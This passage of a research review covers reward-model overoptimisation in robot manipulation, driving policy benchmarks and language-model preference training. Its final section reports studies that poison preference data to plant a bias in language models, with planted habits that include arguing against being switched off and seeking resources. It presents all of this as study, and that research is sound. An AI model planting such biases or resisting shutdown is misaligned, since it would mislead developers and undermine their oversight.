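| Ground truth | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

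Training with Robometer brought the success rate to about 27% and the rate of wrong-object failures, in which the robot opened the wrong drawer, to 25%. A developer who looked only at the success rate would have seen a clear improvement.

Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five Robometer runs and changed by −0.4 to +4.1 points in the five ground-truth runs, so the two ranges do not overlap. Only 2 of the 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five separate them this completely, which gives a p-value of 0.008. Three more runs with each reward again showed no overlap. Over all eight runs per reward, Robometer produced 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than the ground truth.

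RoboReward-8B had much the same effect, but this result is only a partly independent replication. Both reward models started from versions of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, and learned from the Open X-Embodiment and RoboArena collections, so they could have inherited the same weakness from either the base model or the training data.

In the published recipe, which Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used for the bowl task, each step carries a penalty and a success probability above 0.6 ends the attempt. In a separate set of drawer attempts, 73% of real successes and 89% of wrong-object failures passed that success test. Robometer made no false declarations of success on the bowl task, so having none on one task does not guarantee having none on another.

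Luo and colleagues also ruled out several other explanations. The Robometer policies had moved about as far from the starting policy as the ground-truth policies (a KL divergence of 2.46 against 2.33 per decision). The difference between the two rewards remained when the threshold for counting the wrong drawer as opened was varied from 5 to 50 mm.

They repeated the experiment on a second cabinet layout with a policy that had already trained on learned rewards. Training with Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8 points, while training with a ground-truth reward raised success by 13.3 points and lowered wrong-object failures by 1.6 points. Robometer training mostly turned ineffective attempts into effective ones, some of them on the wrong drawer. Across five runs, with the same starting conditions compared before and after training, 302 failures of other kinds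 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures, while only 45 successes became wrong-object failures.

### The same policies on a physical robot

Luo and colleagues then ran seven of the policies on a real Franka arm, with a cabinet and cameras arranged as in the simulation. They tested the starting policy, three policies trained on Robometer and three trained on the ground truth, for a total of 120 trials per condition.

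| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the ground truth | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Policies trained with Robometer had a wrong-object failure rate 14.2 percentage points higher than policies trained with the ground-truth reward, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. Luo and colleagues chose this comparison before the first trial. Each Robometer policy opened the wrong drawer in 9 to 11 of its 40 trials, compared with 3 to 5 for the ground-truth policies.

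All the training was in simulation, so the trials show that the behaviour carries over to a real robot, but they don't show whether training on real camera images would produce it. The videos suggest that it could, because Robometer scored the starting policy's real wrong-object failures at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.34 for its successes and 0.10 for all its trials. The first two averages come from only 10 and 13 trials.

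### Why the accuracy check passed

The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of how well scores separate two groups. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the starting policy's 512 attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which looks good.

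Those attempts included 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures. The overall AUROC is an average over the two kinds of failure, weighted by how common each one is:

overall AUROC = λ × (AUROC against wrong-object failures) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC against other failures)

where λ is the share of failures that are wrong-object failures, here 72/424 or 17%. With the measured values,

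0.850 ≈ 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914

Robometer could distinguish successes from ineffective attempts, but it was barely better than chance at distinguishing successes from wrong-object failures. Its overall AUROC mostly reflected the ineffective attempts, which made up 83% of the failures. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, that AUROC would still have been 0.76.

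Something similar happened with the second cabinet layout. Across all attempts by the starting and trained policies, the AUROC was 0.813, but for separating successes from wrong-object failures it was 0.372, which is worse than guessing. Of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, 13 were wrong-object failures.

To find out what Robometer was responding to, Luo and colleagues rescored a set of videos with different instructions. When they changed the instruction to "pick up the cup", the average score for attempts that had opened the middle drawer fell from 0.68 to 0.01. When they changed it to "open the top drawer", the score for those attempts rose to 0.75, even though they had opened the wrong drawer. Attempts that had opened the top drawer scored only 0.60. Robometer evidently detected that the task involved a drawer but not which drawer. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake.

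A simple lack of failures in the training data does not explain this. Robometer learned from over a million recordings, including many failures, and the recordings were often paired with the instruction for a different task. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

### Why the success check passed

The low scores of ineffective attempts also explain why success could rise. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-object failures, compared with 0.32 across all attempts. Because both outcomes scored well above the overall mean, the growth condition for light training implies that both should become more common and ineffective attempts less common.

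Luo and colleagues tested how well this accounts for the size of the changes. They gave more weight to the starting policy's high-scoring attempts until the average score had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted an increase of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, while the eight Robometer runs produced increases of 10.0 and 10.2. The method predicts the direction of a change better than its size, because reweighting only changes how often the policy's existing behaviours are counted, while training can also create new ones.

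Success can also fall when optimisation is stronger. In another set of experiments, the researchers left the diffusion policy unchanged and trained only a selector, which chose one of 24 fixed noise sequences for the policy to start from. In one drawer run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts. The selector had concentrated on the few sequences with the highest scores, and these mostly opened the wrong drawer. Successes fell from 12 to 4, so in this case a developer would have noticed the problem from the success rate.

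The selector experiments covered both tasks, two reward models and two training algorithms. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the 20 runs, so the problem occurs with both algorithms but not in every run. In the 26 settings where Luo and colleagues could calculate a prediction, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89.

### Predictions made before training

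Luo and colleagues had explained the main drawer results after seeing them, so for a stronger test they wrote down their predictions for a second task before training. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that was either blue or nearly the same red.

The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position. When the researchers swapped the two cubes, it usually went to the same place and so stacked the other cube. The important comparison was therefore between the scores of wrong and correct stacks.

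Robometer scored stacks higher when they used the cube from the second of the two positions, whichever of the red cubes was there. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that wrong stacks would increase only when the near-red decoy was in the second position and was the only decoy used in training. In the last arrangement below, they trained with both the near-red and blue decoys. Robometer scored blue stacks so low that the policy would get a higher average score by choosing the target's position.

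| Arrangement | Mean score, wrong stacks | Mean score, correct stacks | Prediction | Wrong stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, near-red and blue decoys | 0.45 | 0.67 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the two arrangements without an increase, success reached 88% and 84%. Training on the ground truth eliminated wrong stacks in all three arrangements. The first two arrangements are especially clear evidence because they had the same reward model, task and starting policy, and only the positions of the cubes changed.

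The predictions depended on choosing the right comparison. In both arrangements where wrong stacks disappeared, those stacks had scored above the average for all attempts (0.52 against 0.34, and 0.45 against 0.30). The rule that worked for the drawers would therefore have wrongly predicted an increase in both. To apply the theory, a developer must work out which outcomes the policy can exchange for one another, which may be hard for a robot that does many tasks.

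### A check that needs no training

Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a four-step check:

1. Run the starting policy once on the evaluation tasks.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

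The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. A simulator can label the attempts, and for a physical robot a person can label them from video.

The check predicted correctly in all nine sets of training runs where it was applied, and seven of those predictions came before training. The nine results are not independent, though. They cover only two tasks, with three to eight runs for each learned reward, and eight of the nine rewards are forms of Robometer. The check also relies on average scores, so a few extremely high scores could make its prediction wrong if training is strong.

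When the check gives a warning, training more gently only delays the problem. On the second cabinet layout, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after 10 rounds of Robometer training, 2.0 after 20, 2.7 after 30 and 3.8 after 40. The researchers also tried subtracting the score an attempt would get under the instruction to open the top drawer. This made the ranking worse, because Robometer gave successes an even higher score under that instruction.

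A small classifier did solve the problem on this layout. Luo and colleagues trained it to recognise success from 384 simulator-labelled attempts. When they used its output as the reward, success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-object failures fell by 1.2. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score gave almost the same result, so Robometer added no measurable benefit. But the classifier works for only one task and needs labels, which a general reward model is supposed to make unnecessary.

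### Removing the reward for moving the wrong object

The researchers' other remedy needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, a program returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, renders the eight images again and gives them to Robometer. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer in its original position, so they show no progress.

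On the starting policy's drawer attempts, this reduced the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Wrong-object failures now scored below the overall average of 0.27, so the check predicted that they would not increase. Training on the new reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same changes as training on the ground truth. In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had risen to 69%, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, the policies trained with re-rendered images had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials and succeeded in 18.3%.

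Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help, so the benefit came from the reset. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm, was too strict for the drawers. The starting policy had moved another drawer by more than 1 mm in 85 of its 88 successes, and training under the rule reduced successes to 25 out of 512 attempts.

The method requires a simulator that can move objects back and a way to tell which objects the instruction names. It stops rewarding the robot for disturbing other objects but doesn't penalize it for doing so. If a robot delivered a cup but knocked over a vase that the instruction didn't mention, the program would put the vase upright before Robometer received the images, so fixing one blind spot this way could make another worse.

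### Failures that nobody has named

The check can flag only failures that someone has thought to label. Luo and colleagues defined wrong-object failures to include only attempts that failed the task, so an attempt that opened both drawers counted as a success. They therefore also counted how often the upper drawer opened, whether or not the task succeeded.

Across the eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points, but about half of that gain came from attempts that also opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further. Successes without this side effect rose by 4.8 points, compared with 10.8 under the ground-truth reward. The simulator recorded the upper drawer's movement, but the original labels for successful attempts did not use it.

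Other problems could still be hidden in the same way. After Robometer training, nearly half of all drawer attempts were still "other failures", and a second kind of bad behaviour could have been growing more common among them. There could also be problems among the successes, because a robot that violently pulled the middle drawer open would count as successful.

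## Closed-loop tests of driving policies trained from human driving

Driving researchers have many more recordings of people driving than robotics researchers have of people doing robot tasks, but the driving recordings contain few crashes and few recoveries from mistakes. Researchers use them to train policies by imitation, to train reward models and to build tests, so the same gap can appear in all three. Many driving policies use no learned reward and are trained only by imitation or on hand-written rules. A reward model can't have caused these policies' failures, but the failures can show what a reward model trained on the same recordings might also miss.

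### Small errors that no recording contains

Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon (2026), in *BranchDrive*, point out that a driving log contains only the action the driver took and what happened next. If a driver braked for a blocked lane, the log cannot show whether steering around the blockage would have been safe. They therefore ran twelve alternative manoeuvres from each decision point in a simulator. They made 24,116 attempts, but after removing runs that failed their checks, they had complete sets for only 606 decision points.

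Small errors build up in closed loop partly because a policy that imitates people has no examples of how to return from positions the human driver never reached. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured this at junctions for a policy called garage. Garage's planned position two seconds ahead fell outside a 1 m corridor around the human's path in 2–3% of frames when it planned from the human driver's recorded positions, and in 12% when it drove the car itself.

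Driving benchmarks differ in how far they let such errors develop.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Does the car's own driving change what it meets? |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | Progress, comfort, collisions and rule-following in scenes that start from real logs | Yes, and other vehicles can react |
| NAVSIM | Safety, progress and comfort of a four-second plan made at one recorded moment | No |
| Bench2Drive | Route completion and infractions on 220 routes in CARLA, a simulator with game-engine graphics | Yes |
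| HUGSIM, AlpaSim, Odyssey | Drives of 20 to 100 seconds in photorealistic scenes rebuilt from real logs | Yes |

NAVSIM's second version adds a step in which the policy plans again from a view near where the human driver was four seconds later. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) calls this pseudo-closed-loop. The benchmark's developers rendered the views in advance, so a policy never sees a view that its own plan produced.

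### A reward model that learned a benchmark's score

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DriveReward*, trained a reward model with one billion parameters to judge a planned path. Its input is the front camera image, the car's speed and acceleration, and the navigation instruction. It predicts seven scores, and NAVSIM's own rules supplied the labels for five of them. The reward for training policies combines these five just as NAVSIM does:

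score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each term lies between 0 and 1. Leaving the road reduces the whole score to zero, while a very uncomfortable plan loses at most a sixth. Other developers have trained reward models on rule-based scores. Yang and colleagues describe IRL-VLA, whose developers train a reward model on NAVSIM's extended score and then use it for training with PPO.

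Chen and colleagues added faulty paths to the training data because recorded driving is mostly safe. Even so, the reward model's collision judgements matched the rule-based ones on only 81% of 5,000 test samples. Its judgements about red lights and solid lines matched 98% of the labels, but another vision-language model, Qwen3.5, produced those labels, and few of the paths broke either rule.

In the first test, Chen and colleagues trained three policies on the reward model's predicted score and measured their real NAVSIM scores, which rose by 1.2 to 1.6 points out of 100, for example from 85.6 to 86.8. The test scenes were new, so the reward model had learned something general. But the same rules produced both the NAVSIM scores and the reward model's training labels, so neither would penalise a fault that the rules don't cover. In one of their examples, a car should take a side road on the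 right but drives straight on. NAVSIM gives it a high score because it hits nothing and stays on the road.

The total score can also rise while safety falls. In a separate experiment, the reward model chose the best of four plans from a policy called AdaThinkDrive. The NAVSIM score rose from 90.3 to 90.5 because the progress term rose from 84.4 to 87.1, but the terms for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision all fell slightly.

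For the closed-loop test, Chen and colleagues trained a policy on Bench2Drive's data with three different rewards and let each version drive in CARLA.

| Training | Driving score | Routes completed successfully | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| Imitation, then the learned reward | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Imitation, then NAVSIM's rules | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
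| Imitation, then the rules plus learned scores for legality and following instructions | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

Bench2Drive is a much more independent test of this reward model, which learned its scores from real drives in other places. In the CARLA simulator, the roads and images are different, the car's mistakes affect the situations it faces next, and the simulator records actual collisions. The learned reward improved the driving score about three quarters as much as the rules themselves did. With only 220 routes, chance could explain the difference in success rate between the two. The test is still not fully independent, because both the driving score and the reward penalise collisions. It can show that the reward model helps a car avoid known faults, but not that the model detects faults missing from both sets of rules.

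The comfort results show why it is useful to measure more than the driving score. Comfort fell by more than half under the learned reward, while on NAVSIM a policy built on the same base model had kept a comfort score of 100 after training. It fell even further under NAVSIM's rules, which compute comfort directly, so the reward model's errors don't explain the loss. This holds even though nearly every path in the training data had a perfect comfort score, which could have given the reward model a blind spot. The more likely cause is the rules or the way the policy was trained on them.

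*Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) also tests learned scores in closed loop, using scorers trained only on the quality of open-loop plans. On NavSafe-∞, a benchmark of 280 dangerous situations, a scorer raised a policy's success rate from 29.4% to 31.1%, or about five more situations. In 100 AlpaSim scenes with eight candidate plans, the average score rose and the car left the road less often, but collisions increased slightly.

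### Removing the collision penalty

*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) takes its reward from general vision-language models without training them on driving. Gaps in this reward come from the models' original training data and the wording of the prompts, not from driving logs.

The main component is CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text. It compares a view of the road from above with two sentences, "The road is clear with no car accidents" and "Two cars have collided with each other on the road". When a detector finds a person, bicycle, motorcycle or animal, a larger model uses the last few camera images to describe the danger, and CLIP compares the current image with that description. The combined result sets a target speed, which is lower when the scene looks more dangerous. At each step the policy receives a reward between 0 and 1 for keeping to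 that speed, staying in its lane and driving steadily. A collision normally brings a large penalty.

To test whether policies could learn safe driving from the reward without this penalty, Huang and colleagues set the penalty to zero and trained policies in one CARLA town with cars, pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles. They compared the reward with two others, with three training runs for each. VLM-RL, their earlier reward, uses only the two fixed sentences, and ChatScene is a hand-written reward for smooth driving.

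| Reward | Episodes with a vehicle collision | Episodes in which the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Distance per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVLM-RL | 23% | 27% | 865 m |
| VLM-RL | 17% | 34% | 1,024 m |
| ChatScene | 81% | 33% | 1,390 m |

The separate counts matter because the experiment did not remove every penalty for a collision. Hitting another vehicle still ended the episode, so the policy lost all the reward it could have earned afterwards. Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist did not end the episode, so the third column is the better test of what the policy learned from the reward itself.

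VLM-RL's sentence about danger mentions only cars. Policies trained on it had the fewest collisions with vehicles and the most with other road users, as one would expect if the wording had left a blind spot. DriveVLM-RL's policies hit other road users in fewer episodes, though still in more than a quarter. They also drove shorter distances, which could account for much of this advantage. The share of episodes with such a collision, divided by the distance driven, is about 0.32 per kilometre for DriveVLM-RL, 0.33 for VLM-RL and 0.24 for ChatScene. The total number of these collisions during training also varied greatly between DriveVLM-RL's three runs, with a mean of 476 and a standard deviation of 176.

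With the penalty restored, DriveVLM-RL had the highest success rate on ten test routes in the same town, 57% compared with 40% for VLM-RL. Its average collision speed was 1.8 km/h, compared with 10.1 km/h for VLM-RL. In four unfamiliar towns, its success rate averaged only 6%, below ChatScene's 14%, although its collisions were still the slowest.

Evaluators need a second measure alongside collisions, because a reward that encourages standing still can look very safe if they count only crashes. In the same tests, policies trained on four other vision-language rewards had at most 0.07 collisions per episode, fewer than DriveVLM-RL's 0.20, but they averaged less than 0.4 km/h and completed none of the routes.

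### Simple turns

Gao and colleagues asked whether leading driving policies can turn at a junction, where failure is harder to excuse than in a rare emergency. Their benchmark has 269 turns from HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey. A policy fails a turn if the car leaves the road, causes a collision, doesn't take the turn, stalls or never reaches the junction. If another vehicle causes the collision, the turn doesn't count.

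Four of the six published policies tested had NAVSIM scores close to the human driver's, and 86–95% of those four policies' plans for turns on NAVSIM succeeded under a strict rule. In closed loop, under a more lenient rule, the six policies passed 36% of turns on average. The best result by any policy on any simulator was 68%, while replays of the human drives passed 88–100%. Failed turns most often ended with the car leaving the road or hitting something beside it, and only about a tenth ended in collisions with other vehicles.

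These results do not isolate the effect of a learned reward, because the policies learned mainly by imitation, and some developers also trained theirs on rule-based scores of plans that start from recorded positions. The turns do show what such scores can miss, and DriveReward's labels also come from plans that start at recorded moments.

To find the cause, Gao and colleagues had the policies drive each HUGSIM turn from eight slightly different starts. Depending on the policy, between 23% and 69% of turns succeeded from some starts and failed from others. Successful and failed attempts usually looked alike ten metres before the junction and diverged only inside it.

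The researchers then rotated the car by 4° at the entrance to the junction on turns that three policies normally passed. Rotating it in the harmful direction, which differed between policies, made 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns fail. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm caused one failure in 176 attempts. On turns that had failed, they rotated each plan to correct the car's heading error, usually by less than 2°. This rescued 36 of 71 turns, while rotating by the same angle in a random direction rescued three. A small heading error that the policy doesn't correct is therefore enough to cause many of the failures.

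Gao and colleagues also trained their own policy, starting from openpilot, an open-source lane-keeping system. Its pass rate on AlpaSim rose from 19% to 51% after training on human logs. They then let it drive and labelled each position it reached with a path back to the human's line, which raised the rate to 76%. Without these labels, the policy passed 9 to 15 percentage points fewer turns on each of the three simulators. Pushing the car off course during further training taught the policy to recover from such pushes but didn't improve its ordinary turns.

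A policy's published scores can be higher on the benchmark its developers worked with. Five of the seven policies, including the researchers' own, had such a benchmark. On average, they passed 64% of the turns on that benchmark and 36% on the other two benchmarks. A closed-loop test can become less independent when developers use it repeatedly, even if they never train on its scenes.

### Recorded driving as the standard

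Faults in driving logs can affect grading as well as training. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Waymo Sim Agents, a benchmark of simulated traffic. A policy generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds for up to eight road users. The benchmark gives a higher score when the recorded behaviour is more probable among these versions, based on measures such as speed, distance to other objects, collisions and leaving the road.

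This works badly when the recording contains a mistake. In one scenario, sensor noise made it seem that a human driver had hit the edge of the road. A policy trained only by imitation left the road in 6.7% of its simulated drives and scored 0.771 on this measure. After reinforcement learning, the rate fell to 0.5%. But because the policy now almost never reproduced the false collision, its score on the measure dropped to 0.176 and its overall realism score fell from 0.700 to 0.550.

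Wang and colleagues reviewed the validation scenarios by hand and found such cases in about 6% of them. Some come from incomplete maps, which can make a car entering a car park appear to cross the road's edge. The fault lies in the evaluation, not in a learned reward, because the reinforcement learning used rules for collisions and leaving the road. This fault did not always decide the overall ranking. Across their whole local test set, the same method reduced collisions from 12.4% to 9.3% and slightly raised the realism score. Two other methods reduced collisions further but lowered the realism score, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overly cautious and uniform driving. They add that the benchmark's organisers intended to revise the scoring.

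Such a score is appropriate if the benchmark's goal is to simulate realistic traffic, because a policy that never crashes is unrealistic. It is misleading as a measure of how safely a car drives.

Scores based on human ratings can also have gaps. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a Waymo score that compares a planned path with up to three paths rated by people. The score checks the plan only at three and five seconds ahead, so a policy trained on it could swerve between those times without losing points. The researchers added checks at one, two and four seconds for training and kept the standard score for the final evaluation.

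Training simulators on recorded driving can also distort the traffic around the car under test. If a driver brakes for an obstacle that the recording vehicle can't see, the log records the braking but not its cause. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, argue that simulators trained on such logs learn to make cars stop for no visible reason. They generated several futures from the same start with an existing simulator, used rules to label the failures, and trained an evaluator partly on comparisons between these futures. Using the evaluator to choose among the simulator's possible next actions reduced collisions by 31.2% and traffic violations by 33.2%. This is evidence that a learned preference score can improve simulated traffic, but the rules used for labelling and the final measures cover similar faults.

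### Limits of the simulators

A closed-loop result depends on how the other vehicles behave. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) shows that on a widely used set of nuPlan scenarios, a planner that follows its lane and checks 15 speed options for collisions beats several leading learned planners. The standard traffic in these scenarios follows one simple rule for keeping its distance, so a planner has little need to negotiate with other vehicles.

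Distelzweig and colleagues built 1,000 busier scenarios and varied how the other vehicles were controlled. A policy trained by reinforcement learning on hand-written rewards scored 59 out of 100 among vehicles controlled by the same kind of policy, 45 among rule-based vehicles, and 37 among vehicles that replayed their recorded movements. The researchers conclude that such policies adapt too closely to the traffic they train with. However, easier traffic could explain part of the gap between 59 and 45, because rule-based planners also did better among vehicles with learned policies than among rule-based ones.

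Replayed vehicles cannot brake for a car that arrives earlier or later than the human did, so they may cause collisions that real drivers would avoid. In some HUGSIM scenes, a scripted vehicle instead steers towards the car under test. Gao and colleagues found that a replay of the human drive scored 0.88 without the added vehicles and 0.15 with them. The HUGSIM score thus mostly measures reactions to scripted traffic. Two policies that both scored 0.46 passed 51% and 68% of their turns.

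In some closed-loop tests, driving policies do almost as well without cameras as with them. *Driving on Memory* (2026) reports that a policy without cameras scored 32.2% on HUGSIM scenes, and a similar policy with cameras scored 36.4%. In RealEngine, another photorealistic simulator, the gap between policies with and without cameras was much larger in closed loop than in open loop.

Simulated images and vehicle controls can also affect the result. A policy may learn peculiarities of CARLA's graphics, though the DriveVLM-RL policies avoided most of the work of perception because they received a map drawn from the simulator's true labels. Simulators built from real recordings look more realistic, and Gao and colleagues found that rendering faults did not explain the failed turns. The controller, which turns a plan into steering, mattered more. When they replaced Odyssey's controller with one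 like AlpaSim's, their own policy passed only half as many turns.

Finally, a simulator may record a violation that the score ignores, or it may have no rule against it. NAVSIM's original score does not check traffic lights. According to *SafeDrive* (2026), the extended version adds checks that include traffic lights, lane keeping and driving in the right direction. Gao and colleagues ignored red lights and lane markings to study turning alone, so a car could run every red light and still pass all their turns.

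## Experiments with planted biases in language models

A driving simulator records where every car went, so an evaluator can count collisions without using a reward model. There is no comparable record of the quality of a language model's replies, so some researchers plant a fault they can count. They teach a model a recognisable habit, such as overusing a word, run the usual training on preferences, and then measure the habit with a test that does not depend on the reward model.

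### A second reward model as the measure

The design grew out of experiments that planted no particular fault. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained much smaller reward models on 90% of the labels. They then optimised a policy against a small reward model and scored its replies with the gold one. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-N sampling, it followed

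gold score = d × (a − b × d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy

The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it, so the peak comes at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, then confirmed it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels both gave better gold scores. In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty helped only in the way that stopping early would, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

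Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike any in the training data, because simple random noise would not cause such a fall. For example, if longer answers are always better in the data, the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than anyone wants.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. Their theory predicts that the best achievable gain is proportional to √min(log M, K), where K is the KL divergence the developer allows. The peak gold scores were close to linear in √log M, though for the smallest reward model log M fitted about as well. Under either fit, returns diminish quickly. Five hundred times as many comparisons multiply √log M by only 1.4 and justify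 only a modest increase in K. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted sampled replies and did not train a policy.

The gold model is a separate but not fully independent measure. Gao and colleagues point out that reward models tend to share errors, and that the design cannot detect a mismatch between the labels and what people want. A falling gold score also doesn't identify the behaviour responsible, a difficulty that planting a specific fault removes.

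### A word that comes with better answers

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) planted a bias toward the word "AI" in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They fine-tuned it on two kinds of reply. The good replies were accurate and safe, and nearly every sentence contained "AI". The bad replies told the user to do something harmful and didn't contain the word. To make the bias harder to notice, Hahm and colleagues tied it to prompts containing "can you". The resulting policy used "AI" in 42% of its replies to such prompts and 12% of its replies to others.

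They then followed the standard procedure. The policy wrote four replies to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst formed a preference pair. Only the chosen reply contained "AI" in 41.2% of the pairs, and only the rejected reply did in 0.1%.

GPT-4.1 did not favour the word "AI" itself. When Hahm and colleagues gave it pairs of replies with similar content, it chose the version without the word 79.4% of the time. In the training labels, it had chosen the replies with "AI" because they were better, so the word was confounded with quality. The reward model trained on these labels learned to favour the word. In 1,000 new pairs with similar content, it scored the version with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time, with an average score of 5.84, compared with 5.23 for the version without it.

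PPO training against this reward model raised the share of replies containing "AI" from 19.4% to nearly 100%. DPO had the same effect, and best-of-16 sampling raised the share to 60%. The win rate (how often GPT-4.1 preferred the new replies to the starting policy's) also rose, so a developer who watched only the win rate would have concluded that training was going well.

The count of the word "AI" is independent of both the reward model and GPT-4.1, but the win rate is not, because GPT-4.1 also supplied the training labels. The comparison was also easy to win, because about 80% of the starting policy's replies lacked the word, and Hahm and colleagues had trained the policy to make such replies bad. A reply that mentioned "AI" in every sentence could beat these bad replies and still lose to a good reply without the word. The KL penalty was also very weak (β = 0.001). At that strength, the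 exact solution would turn even the 0.61-point gap between matched replies into a near-certain preference for "AI". A stronger penalty would probably have slowed the spread.

People, like GPT-4.1, tended to prefer replies containing "AI". Hahm and colleagues recruited 20 participants online, who each picked the best and worst of four replies to each of 50 prompts. Of the 993 usable cases, "AI" appeared in the best reply but not the worst in 36.05%, and in the worst but not the best in 1.31%. The participants and GPT-4.1 agreed on the best reply in just 54% of cases, so the imbalance does not depend on close agreement about individual replies. The survey supports the training labels but not the win rates, because the participants did not judge the trained policy.

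### When the habit spreads

Hahm and colleagues varied the link between the word "AI" and reply quality to test whether it caused the rise in replies containing the word. When the replies with "AI" were only slightly better than the others, best-of-16 sampling still raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%. When the two kinds were about equally good, the share did not rise. The phrase "can you" did not matter. For a policy that mixed good replies with "AI" and bad ones without it on every kind of prompt, the share of replies with "AI" rose from 45.4% to 97.2%.

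Selection by a reward model can make a word more common even if the reward model does not favour it. Hahm and colleagues tested four public reward models that were not trained on the tampered data. In matched pairs, these models scored the version without "AI" higher about 70% to 87% of the time. Yet when they selected among the policy's own replies, the share with "AI" rose as the number of candidates grew. One of them, Skywork-Reward, gave the policy's replies with "AI" an average score of −6 and those without it −37, a gap that outweighed its mild penalty for the word.

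A developer who relied on matched pairs would have cleared all four reward models. Each pair compares two equally good replies, one with the word and one without, but this policy rarely produces such a pair. The same issue arose with the cube-stacking robot.

To isolate the reward model's contribution, the researchers also trained two ordinary models in which the word "AI" had no link to quality, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, using reward models trained on the tampered pairs. When the win rate peaked, the share of replies with "AI" had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% for Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0% for Llama. A biased reward model can therefore pass the habit to a policy with no special tendency towards it, but the effect was much smaller than in the main experiment.

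A small share of tampered pairs was enough to bias a reward model. Hahm and colleagues mixed pairs in which only the chosen reply contained "AI" into an ordinary preference dataset. When these pairs made up 5% of the total, best-of-N sampling increased the word's frequency about as much as it had with the original tampered data, probably because the word is rare in the ordinary pairs and few of them can correct the bias.

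With the same procedure, best-of-N sampling made nine other habits more common. Three were propaganda, including claims that women are superior to men and praise for militarism. Three promoted Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike. In the remaining three, the model argued against being switched off, asked for more information and resources, or tried to improve its own reasoning. Hahm and colleagues did not report training with PPO or DPO for these habits. For all but the brands, they used a language model to recognise the habit, which is less certain than counting a word.

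### Attempts to stop it

Hahm and colleagues tested three kinds of reward model that other researchers had designed to resist overoptimisation. InfoRM is meant to discard information that does not help predict the preference. WARM averages the weights of several reward models. RRM adds training pairs that include replies to other prompts, so that features unrelated to the prompt are spread more evenly between chosen and rejected replies.

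| Reward model | Prefers "AI" in matched pairs | Highest share of replies with "AI" under PPO | Win rate reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARM | 97% | 100% | over 90% |
| RRM | 63% | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 87% | 59% | 64% |

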